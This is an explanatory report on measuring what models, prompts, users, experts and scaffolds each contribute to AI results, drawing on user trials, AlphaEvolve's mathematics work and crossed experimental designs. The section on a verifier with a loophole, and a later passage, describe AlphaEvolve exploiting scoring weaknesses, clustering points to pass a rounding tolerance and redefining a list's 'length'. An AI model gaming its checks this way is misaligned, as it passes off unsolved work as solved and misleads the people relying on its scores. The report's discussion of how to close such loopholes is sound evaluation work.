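Prompts that suit one model may not make full use of its successor. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this with the image generator DALL-E 2 and its successor, DALL-E 3. The experiment took place in December 2023, so the results are dated, but the method is still useful.

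The 1,893 people in the final sample each had 25 minutes to try to reproduce a target picture, using at least ten prompts. They did not know which model they were using. Each prompt's score was the average similarity between the target and ten images generated from that prompt. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target and also wrote different prompts.

To separate the two causes, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Let Q(model, prompts) be the average score of a model with a set of prompts. The total gain then splits into two parts:

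- the model effect, Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts);
- the prompting effect, Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts).

The model effect accounted for 51% of the gain and the prompting effect for 49%, so a tester who reused the old prompts would have missed about half of the improvement users got. As with other kinds of help, the split may depend on whether the tester changes the model or the prompts first.

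A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, where GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. This reduced the gain from the better model by 58%. Users could not see the rewriting, so a tester should check for it when two groups use the same model through different products.

Replaying prompts worked well here because the image generators had no memory of earlier prompts. In a chat, a user's third message usually responds to the model's second answer, so it may not make sense if a different model gives a different answer. Testers can replay opening messages across chat models, but to compare whole conversations they need new users for each model.

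### When the public asks for medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared models alone with people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, usually internet search or their own knowledge.

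When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

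The transcripts show where the loss of about 60 points on conditions occurred. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, so part of the loss happened before the model had made any useful suggestion. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. The rest of the loss occurred when users left the right suggestion out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, and some of the loss may be due to the scoring, which required only one relevant condition and so favoured longer lists.

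Not all of these failures were the users' fault. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one got advice from the model to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The models tested alone also received a complete description written by doctors, an advantage no patient has. The 94.9% therefore measures what the models could do with good information, and the comparison doesn't show how much a better strategy alone would have helped.

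The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. A newer model may ask for missing symptoms without prompting, which would fix one of the main weaknesses. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Their results support that caution, because the models' scores on matching exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models.

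Simulated users were also a poor substitute for real ones. An AI model playing the patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Its results also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, it chose the right action either every time or never. The scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were not generally the ones that were hard for people.

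In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman found a similar mismatch outside medicine. They had people answer 396 MMLU questions alone or in conversation with one of two models, and collected 7,336 conversations. A model's accuracy on its own did not predict the accuracy of users working with it.

### Skill with AI and skill at the task

A person who does well with AI may simply have been good at the task already. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to separate the two using results from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

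1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the person's ability and d is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance, and when ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Because the method takes difficulty into account, it can compare people who answered different questions.

Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that the two are statistically distinct, by about five standard errors in a test of how well their model predicts new answers. People who gained more from AI on questions it could solve alone also tended to gain more on questions it could not (correlation 0.80). That would be surprising if skill with AI were only a readiness to copy its answers.

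People scored 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than without AI, and 23 points higher with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now outdated. People with high ability did best overall, but those with low ability gained most. The gap of only 6 points between the models suggests that testing with users can make a strong and a weak model look more alike than they are, so it is a poor way to rank models' underlying abilities.

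The people who did well with AI also tended to be good at inferring what someone else knows and adapting to it, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. This ability did not predict how well they did alone. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that using AI well depends less on special phrases than on working out what the model needs to be told, which fits the medical conversations in which patients left out symptoms. But a correlation can't show that training people in this ability would improve their results. The 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that people with no theory of mind get no benefit from AI. Its estimate for such people is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which is too wide to rule out a benefit.

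The large gains in this study are compatible with the lack of gains in the medical one. Riedl and Weidmann compared people who had AI with people working alone, while the medical control group could search the internet. A reasoning problem also includes most of the information the model needs, whereas a patient has to decide what to tell the model.

There is less evidence on subject knowledge because few experiments vary it separately from prompting skill. In a study by Dell'Acqua and Ayoubi, research staff without AI tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff proposed commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed a balanced mixture. This suggests AI may make up for some missing knowledge, though balanced proposals aren't necessarily correct. Finding errors in a proof or a laboratory protocol probably depends more on the user's own knowledge, and specialists steering AlphaEvolve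 are a strong example of this.

### Novices in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little subject knowledge, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through tasks that together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

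The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people (5.2%) in the group with language models did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

The trial had only nine successes, too few to show that the models made no difference. The ratio between the groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they planned the trial. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

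Less demanding measures favoured the people with models. In the cell task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the people without models (p = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

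These figures don't measure the most that the models could have contributed. The participants had ordinary chat access, with no scaffold built for the work and no specialist to correct the answers. Their use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped the model find a fault. Heavier users did no better in the cell task. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more prompting skill than four hours of training provides. Novices may also miss a wrong answer or not know what to ask next.

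Better prompting would not have fixed every problem. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, at least partly because of their own weaknesses. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial also doesn't show what effect newer models would have. GPT-5 became available only in the last fifteen days, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. A model that gets the sequences right would remove one cause of failure, and people now have more practice with AI. But neither change would give a novice manual skill, so the improvement could be large or small. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, which is what a regulator would need.

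### Choosing users, fixing prompts and reporting the spread

The users in a study should represent the people the result is about. Bean and colleagues matched each group to the UK population because they were studying the general public. A test for a hospital should use its nurses and doctors. It helps to record subject knowledge and experience with AI separately, since a professor may have used chatbots less than a student has. Randomly assigning users to models makes it unlikely that one model gets the better users. A control group using its usual tools shows whether AI helps at all.

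The number of people matters more than the number of messages they send. A tester needs nearly 400 people in each group, each doing one task, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 50%. A pilot study should check how often people succeed, because even a large sample gives little information if hardly anyone does, as in the laboratory trial.

Testers should also explain their choice of how much practice to allow. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined earlier experiments and found that participants typically took part only once. Such experiments suit questions about new users. To learn how a tool would help people who use it every day, testers should let participants practice on tasks that won't appear in the test and show them which of their answers were right.

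Whether to fix the prompts depends on the purpose of the comparison. If testers fix them, five or ten versions of the instructions are better than one, and all should be written before anyone sees the results. Where format might matter, some versions should ask for open answers. Testers should run every version on every model and have people check a sample of the grading. If users write their own prompts, testers should save them so they can replay the opening messages on other models.

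Evaluators should report the result for each prompt as well as the average. If one model leads on nine out of ten prompts, the ranking is fairly secure, but if the lead changes with the wording, evaluators should report that too. The median user's result and the results of the lowest and highest tenth of users are more informative than an average alone. An average success rate of 50% can mean that every user succeeds about half the time, or that half of them nearly always succeed and the rest nearly always fail.

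Some of the spread in users' scores is luck. Suppose each user does ten equally hard tasks and the average success rate is 50%. Even if all users were equally skilled, their scores would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 16 points. If the observed standard deviation is 20 points, the real differences in skill have a standard deviation of only about 13. The best score therefore usually overstates the best user's skill. A tester who wants to know what skilled users can achieve should give the top scorers a second set of tasks. The medical study had at most two scenarios per person, which was enough to compare groups but too few to identify skilled individuals. To separate skill with AI from skill at the subject, each person needs to do several tasks with AI and several without it, in random order.

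## Accounting for expert help, as in AlphaEvolve's work with Terence Tao

A mathematician who uses AlphaEvolve describes the problem, writes the program that scores the answers, suggests ideas for the search, and interprets and judges what the system finds. This makes it hard to compare the AlphaEvolve results of Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, and his three co-authors with those of another system or user.

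### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects by improving the programs that produce them. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 50 points that must have as many links as possible without any closed loops of three or four links. A traditional search starts with a random network and keeps small changes that improve it. AlphaEvolve instead changes the code that builds the network. The best network is very regular, so a short program can describe it, and changing one line of that program can move dozens of links at once.

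A run has four steps:

1. The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a verifier and a simple starting program.
2. The verifier runs the program and scores what it produces. In the example, the score would be the number of links minus a penalty for forbidden loops.
3. A language model receives some of the better programs found so far, together with the user's advice, and writes altered versions of them.
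4. The verifier scores the new versions, and the better ones join the population of programs that the model will work from next.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of the system's users, reports that a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025) explains that many of the language model's mistakes do no harm, because programs containing them score badly and drop out. A few of the model's odder ideas help the search escape from solutions that no small change can improve.

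Calling a language model takes much longer than testing one candidate, so Tao and his colleagues mostly used what they call search mode. In this mode, each program is a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. The program is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of candidates. The user ends up with a good object, but the chain of programs that led to it may be hard to understand.

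In generalizer mode, the program has to solve the problem for any size, and its score is an average over many sizes. The aim is to use good solutions for small sizes to find a rule that holds for all sizes. Georgiev and colleagues found that showing the system fewer examples, limited to the best solutions for small sizes, produced programs that generalised better.

### What people contribute

A second team that wanted to match AlphaEvolve's results would need more than the same software.

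| Human contribution | Example | What a second team would need |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Mostly problems that ask for the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity | The same list, including the failures |
| Verifier | A program that checks whether a sofa can pass round a corner | The same program |
| Score function (the formula inside the verifier) | Measuring how far cylinders are from touching, instead of counting those that touch | The same formula |
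| Starting program | A naive solution, or code for a known construction | The same code |
| Hints | A target to aim for, a theorem or a research paper | The same text |
| Interpretation | Recognising a familiar shape in the output | A specialist to examine the results |

Expert interpretation is easy to overlook because it happens after the run. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a case from October 2025 in which the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg asked Adam Zsolt Wagner, one of Tao's co-authors at Google DeepMind, to use AlphaEvolve on a question about the ways to shuffle a deck of cards. They wanted pairs of arrangements with a very complex set of other arrangements between them. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and wrote about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. He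 and four colleagues then worked out that the arrangements in between formed a high-dimensional cube, which none of them had been looking for and which a user who looked only at the score would have missed.

Tao's own follow-up work also started from AlphaEvolve results that needed interpretation. One problem was to find how small a Nikodym set can be in a space where each coordinate takes only finitely many values. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point of the space has a line through it that lies entirely in the set, except perhaps for that point itself. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found new examples by removing curved surfaces from the space. The team then realised that removing points at random gave smaller sets, which Tao calls obvious in retrospect. But the surfaces gave the team the idea for a hybrid method, removing random surfaces and then tidying up, which produced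 smaller sets than either method alone. Tao reports that the proofs for this result are entirely human, so AlphaEvolve contributed an idea that his team developed into a theorem.

### Results on 67 problems

The four mathematicians began in January 2025 and tried a new problem every day or two for a few months. By late May they had tried 67. Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. Preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours.

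Many of the improvements were tiny. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one from 592 to 593. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. Other improvements were larger. For example, it raised a bound in the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture from 1.612 to 1.668, and Tao later proved a general result inspired by the form of those solutions.

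The counts don't give a success rate for mathematics in general, because Georgiev and colleagues mostly chose problems that suit the method, and some had known answers that AlphaEvolve could only match. They also published the failures, including problems they tried only briefly, which makes their record more useful than a list of successes.

Deciding what counts as an improvement also takes knowledge of the field. In one four-dimensional problem, the team thought AlphaEvolve had clearly beaten the best known construction, until they discovered that Bukh and Chao had already published essentially the same one. Tao says it is unclear whether the model had learned the construction from their paper in training or found it independently. With less knowledge of the literature, the team might have claimed a much larger advance.

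Results also depended on when the team stopped. On one problem, a quick AlphaEvolve run raised a lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 by other means. When Tao's team saw this, they ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours and got 0.961.

Georgiev and colleagues also tested how computing power and the choice of language model affect a run. They chose the problem of minimizing the peak overlap between a function and a reversed copy of itself because its verifier is fast. They varied the number of parallel threads (copies of the search running at the same time) and averaged over 100 runs with two threads and 10 runs with twenty. With twenty threads, AlphaEvolve beat the published bound much sooner, but at a higher total cost because it made more calls to the language model.

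The model test compared 50 runs with a cheap model and 20 with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still far cheaper overall, and many cheap runs could beat the published bound for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using a cheap model occasionally alongside an expensive one sometimes beat using the expensive model alone, possibly because it added variety to the suggestions.

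### Runs with and without expert advice

None of these tests varied the user. Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" for specialists, but this is their own observation from running the experiments, not the result of a controlled trial. They don't report how many users they compared or how large the difference was. They also say they got better at prompting with practice, so an expert's better result may partly reflect experience with the tool. Javier Gómez-Serrano, another co-author, told Quanta Magazine that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, though the team doesn't know why.

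Better evidence comes from problems that the team ran both with and without a particular piece of help.

| Problem | Result without the help | Result with the help | Help given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points | Leaves out about q log q points | Leaves out about q^(3/2) points | A statement that a set of this size exists |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | No improvement on 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Code for a known family of sets |
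| A constant in the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, in generalizer mode (the true value is 1.5675) | 1.5 | About 1.533 | Hints about a published construction |
| Overlapping triangles so that they cover little area, for any number of triangles | Worse than the method published by Keich when there are many triangles | Variants of Keich's method that work for more numbers of triangles | Keich's method |

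The Nikodym hint gave only a target, but it had a large effect. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, so the second kind of set leaves out roughly ten times as many points, ignoring constant factors. Perhaps the target led the model to a published method, or caused it to drop approaches that could never reach it.

The difference-base hint supplied part of the solution, whereas the Nikodym target mostly revealed what the system could already do. A difference base for 1 to n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a base for 1 to 6. The score is the square of the set's size divided by n, which is 16/6, or about 2.67, in this example. The best published set had 128 members and covered every number up to 6,166, for a score of 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat that until the team gave it code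 for Singer difference sets, a known construction.

These comparisons are still weak as experiments. The search is random, and the team describes one attempt of each kind without saying how much results vary between identical runs. The team also tried the hint only after seeing the run without it fail.

Tao reports that AlphaEvolve struggled with problems in analytic number theory, which studies whole numbers using calculus, even when it had suitable expert hints. He suggests that the prompts may have been the cause, or that such problems don't suit this kind of search. The team hid from AlphaEvolve what one of these problems was, so its score there doesn't measure the effect of hints. It had to choose weights that prove a lower bound on how common prime numbers are, and it scored 0.938, where a perfect score is 1 and a nineteenth-century method gives 0.9926.

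On some famous problems, AlphaEvolve didn't need expert help. When the best solution was the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, it usually guessed this within two rounds, however much context the team gave. Advice probably matters most when the model can't recall the answer and a specialist knows a method that might lead to it.

Human input can also do harm. In their first problem, the team forced AlphaEvolve to use a search method they had devised, and it did badly. In another case, the experts mistakenly believed they knew the full range of values for which an inequality holds, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested a larger range. They then realized they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions.

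### A verifier with a loophole

The verifier is the clearest case of human input changing a result, because AlphaEvolve is very good at finding a verifier's weaknesses. In one problem, the team asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers usually store distances as rounded decimals, so the first verifier treated two distances as equal if they agreed to high precision.

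Suppose the verifier treats distances as equal when they differ by less than one billionth (the team's actual limit may have been different). A program can then place four corners within a ten-billionth of each other, and another four equally close together some distance away. From any corner in one cluster, the distances to the four corners in the other differ by at most a ten-billionth, so the verifier counts them as equal and all eight corners pass. The polygon gets a perfect score without solving the problem. AlphaEvolve did something very similar, placing many of the points in almost the same location.

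Tao recommends two general repairs, either calculating with exact numbers so that even a tiny difference counts, or working out how large the rounding error could be and scoring the worst case. His team used the second approach for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can slide round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve describes the sofa's position only at separate moments, so a verifier that checked only those moments would miss a sofa that cuts through the wall between two of them. The team's verifier counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. With this verifier, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the optimal sofa and found new designs for a three-dimensional version.

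Expert help can lower a score. If one team writes a strict verifier and another a loose one, the second may report a better score with the same model. Anyone comparing their results should run both teams' solutions through the stricter verifier.

### Eleven outside mathematicians

Tao's team included two people from Google DeepMind, so its results don't show what outsiders can do with AlphaEvolve. The study by Bäuerle and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, gives a better idea of that. They gave the system to 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe for three months. The participants, some of whom rarely write code, ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each, and published several papers.

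They had a lot of support. Each began with a 45-minute introduction, during which the developers helped formulate the first research question. All of them shared a discussion channel with the system's designers and with mathematicians from the development team. They also had no strict limits on computing, while an ordinary research group might not be able to afford even one badly designed multi-day run.

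The software also contained expert help. Its developers had spent nine months working with mathematicians and machine-learning researchers inside the company, and they wrote what they learned into the instructions of an AI assistant that sets up experiments. If a user asks for the largest number of spheres that fit around another sphere, the assistant recommends evolving a search method with a time limit instead of asking for the positions directly. Another AI tool checks the verifier for known loopholes before the run begins. Users of this version therefore get some of the developers' expertise without asking for it.

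The mathematicians still needed advice about scoring. One participant wanted to find the fewest hyperplanes (flat slices through a high-dimensional space) that would cut every edge of a figure. AlphaEvolve soon found the easy solutions and then made no progress, because the score didn't show whether a failed attempt was close to working. The participant suggested giving credit for partial solutions, but warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The developer proposed a large penalty for missed edges.

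The size of the penalty matters. In an invented example, the score is the number of slices plus a penalty for missed edges, and lower is better. If each missed percentage point adds 0.1, five slices that miss 1% of the edges score 5.1 and beat a complete solution with six slices, which scores 6. If each point adds 2, the same five slices score 7 and rank behind the complete solution, while five slices that miss 40% score 85. The search can then rank failures by how close they are to success without preferring them to a valid answer. In this conversation, the mathematician knew the problem and the developer knew the tool. A user without access to the developer would have had to find the formula by trial and error.

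Georgiev and colleagues report a similar change in a problem about cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful than counting how many touched.

Loopholes remained common even with the automatic check. In one run, a program defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. Participants typically started with short runs, looked for exploited loopholes and corrected the set-up before beginning a run of several days.

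Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to learn how experts work with such a system so that they could improve its interface, and they relied on interviews, messages and usage records. They didn't set out to measure how much the tool or the expertise contributed, so the study has no comparison group. All the participants were specialists working in their own fields, and all had AlphaEvolve, the assistant, the discussion channel and the developers' help. The 2,300 experiments don't make up for the lack of a comparison group, since many were slightly altered versions of the same one.

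The published papers are also hard to attribute to independent use. Bäuerle and colleagues list the paper about shuffled cards among the study's outcomes, but according to Quanta Magazine, Ellenberg had asked Wagner to use AlphaEvolve on that question. Wagner is an author of both the study and the earlier paper with Tao.

### Simple methods on well-posed problems

If people do so much of the work by setting up the problem, a much simpler system might do as well once they have finished. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve report. They could not run AlphaEvolve itself, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, and compared it with two simple methods:

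- Random sampling asks the language model for many programs independently and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors and asks for more. It doesn't favour the ones that scored well.

Random sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts with minimal expert knowledge, and a budget of $20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert input.

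The simple methods did not match AlphaEvolve on every problem. On the one about spheres in eleven dimensions, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. The experiment can't show how much of that gap comes from budget, expert knowledge or a better search. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem because of the cost, so some of the close results may be due to luck.

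The formulation of the problem had a larger effect than the choice of search method. One of the nine problems is to find how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both have their last sign change. With the original formulation, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered more kinds of function, and all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. By these rounded figures, the reformulation lowered the bound by about 20 times as much as the original search had.

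Tao's team found the same thing on this problem. When they described the function by the places where it touches zero instead of by a list of coefficients, AlphaEvolve's bound fell from 0.3521 to 0.3216. Other mathematicians have announced a bound of 0.3102 using a kind of function that neither description was designed for, and a better search can't find a function that the description excludes.

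Hints in the prompt affected how quickly a search succeeded. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a problem about packing 26 circles into a square, three times with its usual prompt and three times with minimal instructions. The usual prompt gives the best known result, suggests putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names suitable software. The system found the best published packing in all three runs with the usual prompt and in one of three with the minimal instructions. This is the closest thing here to a controlled test of expert advice, because only the prompt changed. But with only six runs, a split at least this uneven would occur 40% of the time even if the prompts were equally good.

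If one run in three really succeeds without hints, six runs would find the packing about 91% of the time. A user with no expertise but enough money could then match the expert on this problem. Repeated runs wouldn't make up for a poor formulation, because it would limit the best possible result of every run.

The choice of language model may also matter less than AlphaEvolve's reputation suggests, at least on easier problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system and tests it with several models on a circle-packing problem. Four models that are now old beat AlphaEvolve's published result: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini without any changes to the prompts, and the small open model gpt-oss-20B with a longer run.

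Open versions matter because access to AlphaEvolve has been limited. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine described it as not publicly available. In May, Google DeepMind announced in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that it was bringing the system to commercial enterprises with Google Cloud. Researchers without access can use OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, DeepEvolve or CodeEvolve, and Tao's team has published prompts and programs from its experiments. An outsider who reuses that material also benefits from the team's expertise, so their result doesn't show what a beginner would have achieved alone.

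### Replacing expertise or multiplying it

One conclusion people have drawn from AlphaEvolve's results is that such tools reduce the need for expertise. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas his team got comparable ones in a day or two, although they weren't experts in many of the fields. Another conclusion is that the tools multiply the expertise a user already has, since specialists got better results from the same system.

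Both can be true at once. Suppose that in a year of working by hand, specialists could improve 4 of 20 bounds and non-specialists none. With the tool, specialists improve 12 and non-specialists 5. Non-specialists can now do more than specialists used to, but the gap between the groups has grown from 4 to 7. To find out whether this happens in practice, we would need results from both groups with and without the tool. The available evidence comes almost entirely from people who had it, and Gómez-Serrano's "few months" is an estimate of how long someone else would have needed.

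The word "non-expert" is also misleading here, because Tao and Gómez-Serrano are professional mathematicians even when they work outside their own specialities. They know how to turn a question into a bound, recognise a suspicious answer and find the relevant literature. Their success in unfamiliar fields is weak evidence of what an amateur could do.

The evidence suggests that AlphaEvolve reduces the need for some kinds of expertise more than others. It reduces the need for programming. One participant in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues said they would never have got anywhere if they had had to write the code themselves. It also does much of the choosing and tuning of a numerical search. Knowledge of the problem still helps with formulating it, closing loopholes and understanding the answer. The experiments with simple methods support this, because changing the formulation improved the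 results of every method. Google DeepMind quotes Tao as saying that the tool lets mathematicians quickly test inequalities, which improves their intuition and makes proofs easier to find. This benefit is greatest for people who have inequalities to test and can write the proofs.

Subject knowledge matters even more when no program can check the answer. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* states that a mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or a human specialist to certify it. Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, acted as the specialist when he used ChatGPT on a 42-year-old open problem in optimisation. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained some correct and useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He proved a simpler version after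 about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Someone with the same subscription who couldn't tell the correct steps from the wrong ones would probably have made no progress.

When mathematicians and an AI build on each other's work, it may be impossible to divide the credit. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, and two colleagues worked with Google DeepMind staff on a problem in geometry, using two AI systems, one of them publicly available. The AI proved a simple case in a way that revealed an unexpected structure. The mathematicians used that structure to sketch a general proof, and the AI filled in the details. Vakil asked whether the idea was due to the mathematicians or to the model. The mathematicians might not have seen the structure without the AI's proof of the simple case, but the AI had no general argument to complete until they sketched one.

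## Designing a comparison that separates the model from everything around it

Working out what contributed to a benchmark score is easier than dividing credit for a joint proof, because a tester can repeat the same tasks with a different model, scaffold or user and see how the score changes. The tester has to plan which combinations to run, since some sets of runs can't separate the effects of these factors, however many tasks they include.

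### The parts of a score

Statisticians would write the score of one configuration as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + user effect + interactions + noise

The overall mean is the average over every combination in the experiment. The model effect is how many points a model's average lies above or below that mean. Scaffold and user effects are defined the same way. An interaction is how many points better or worse a combination does than its separate effects predict, for instance because one model can't use one scaffold's editing tool. Noise comes from luck in the runs and in the choice of tasks.

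Suppose one laboratory tests model A only in scaffold S, another tests model B only in scaffold T, and their users are alike. The gap between their scores is

gap = difference in model effects + difference in scaffold effects + interactions + noise

Even without interactions or noise, this is one equation with two unknowns. A gap of 16 points could mean that model A is 16 points better than B and the scaffolds are equally good. It could also mean that scaffold S is worth 20 points more than T and model A is 4 points worse than B. Testing more tasks would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. To separate the two effects, at least one model has to run in both scaffolds. In a crossed design, every model runs in every scaffold.

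### A 16-point gap that is mostly scaffold

These invented scores come from a crossed design with two models and two scaffolds.

| | Scaffold S | Scaffold T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| Model B | 66 | 54 | 60 |
| Average | 68 | 58 | 63 |

Comparing A in S with B in T would give A a 16-point lead. Based on the averages, 6 of those points come from the models (66 − 60) and 10 from the scaffolds (68 − 58). If the laboratories had swapped scaffolds, B would have led by 4 points, 66 to 62, because it would have had the better scaffold.

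The interaction here is small. Based on the averages, A would score 71 in S (63, plus 3 for the model and 5 for the scaffold), and it scored 70. The other three predictions are also off by one point.

The credit each kind of help gets depends on the order in which a tester removes it, and the table also accounts for this. Starting from B in T, changing the model first adds 8 points, and then changing the scaffold adds another 8. Changing the scaffold first adds 12 points, and then changing the model adds 4. Averaged over the two orders, the model adds 6 points and the scaffold adds 10, the same as in the table.

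### A ranking that reverses

In another invented case the interaction is large.

| | Scaffold S | Scaffold T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 60 | 66 |
| Model B | 58 | 70 | 64 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Model A leads by 14 points in scaffold S, trails by 10 in scaffold T, and leads by 2 on average. The average applies only to someone who does half of their work in each scaffold. For someone who does a share p of it in S, A's lead is 14p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 42%. No single ranking is informative here, so the tester should report the result for each scaffold separately.

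Zhang and colleagues recommend at least a two-by-two design like these, with scaffolds that differ in some way likely to matter, such as how they compress the history or recover from errors. They ask testers to report the variance across scaffolds, the variance across models, the ratio of the two and the number of ranking reversals. The ratio can mislead on its own. In the second table, the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 97% of the variation among the four scores, compared with 3% in the first table. Yet the average variance is 36 across scaffolds and 37 across models, a ratio that suggests both matter about equally.

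Reporting the interaction as a separate share is clearer. In Zhang and colleagues' three-by-three experiment, the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variation in the published scores, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. The interaction share includes the noise that remains with only two runs of each combination.

They also suggest partial eta-squared, which is the interaction's sum of squares divided by the total of the interaction and noise sums of squares. They warn that it tends to be too high in small experiments and that a large value doesn't imply a reversal. In the first table, for example, it would be close to 1 if there were very little noise, even though A leads with both scaffolds.

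An interaction between model and scaffold can appear on one scale and not on another. Suppose a scaffold raises one model from 90% to 95% and another from 50% to 68%. The second model gains 13 percentage points more than the first, but in log-odds both gain about the same amount. Testers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. A reversal, in which the scaffold changes which model scores higher, is more serious because it remains on either scale.

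### Adding users to the design

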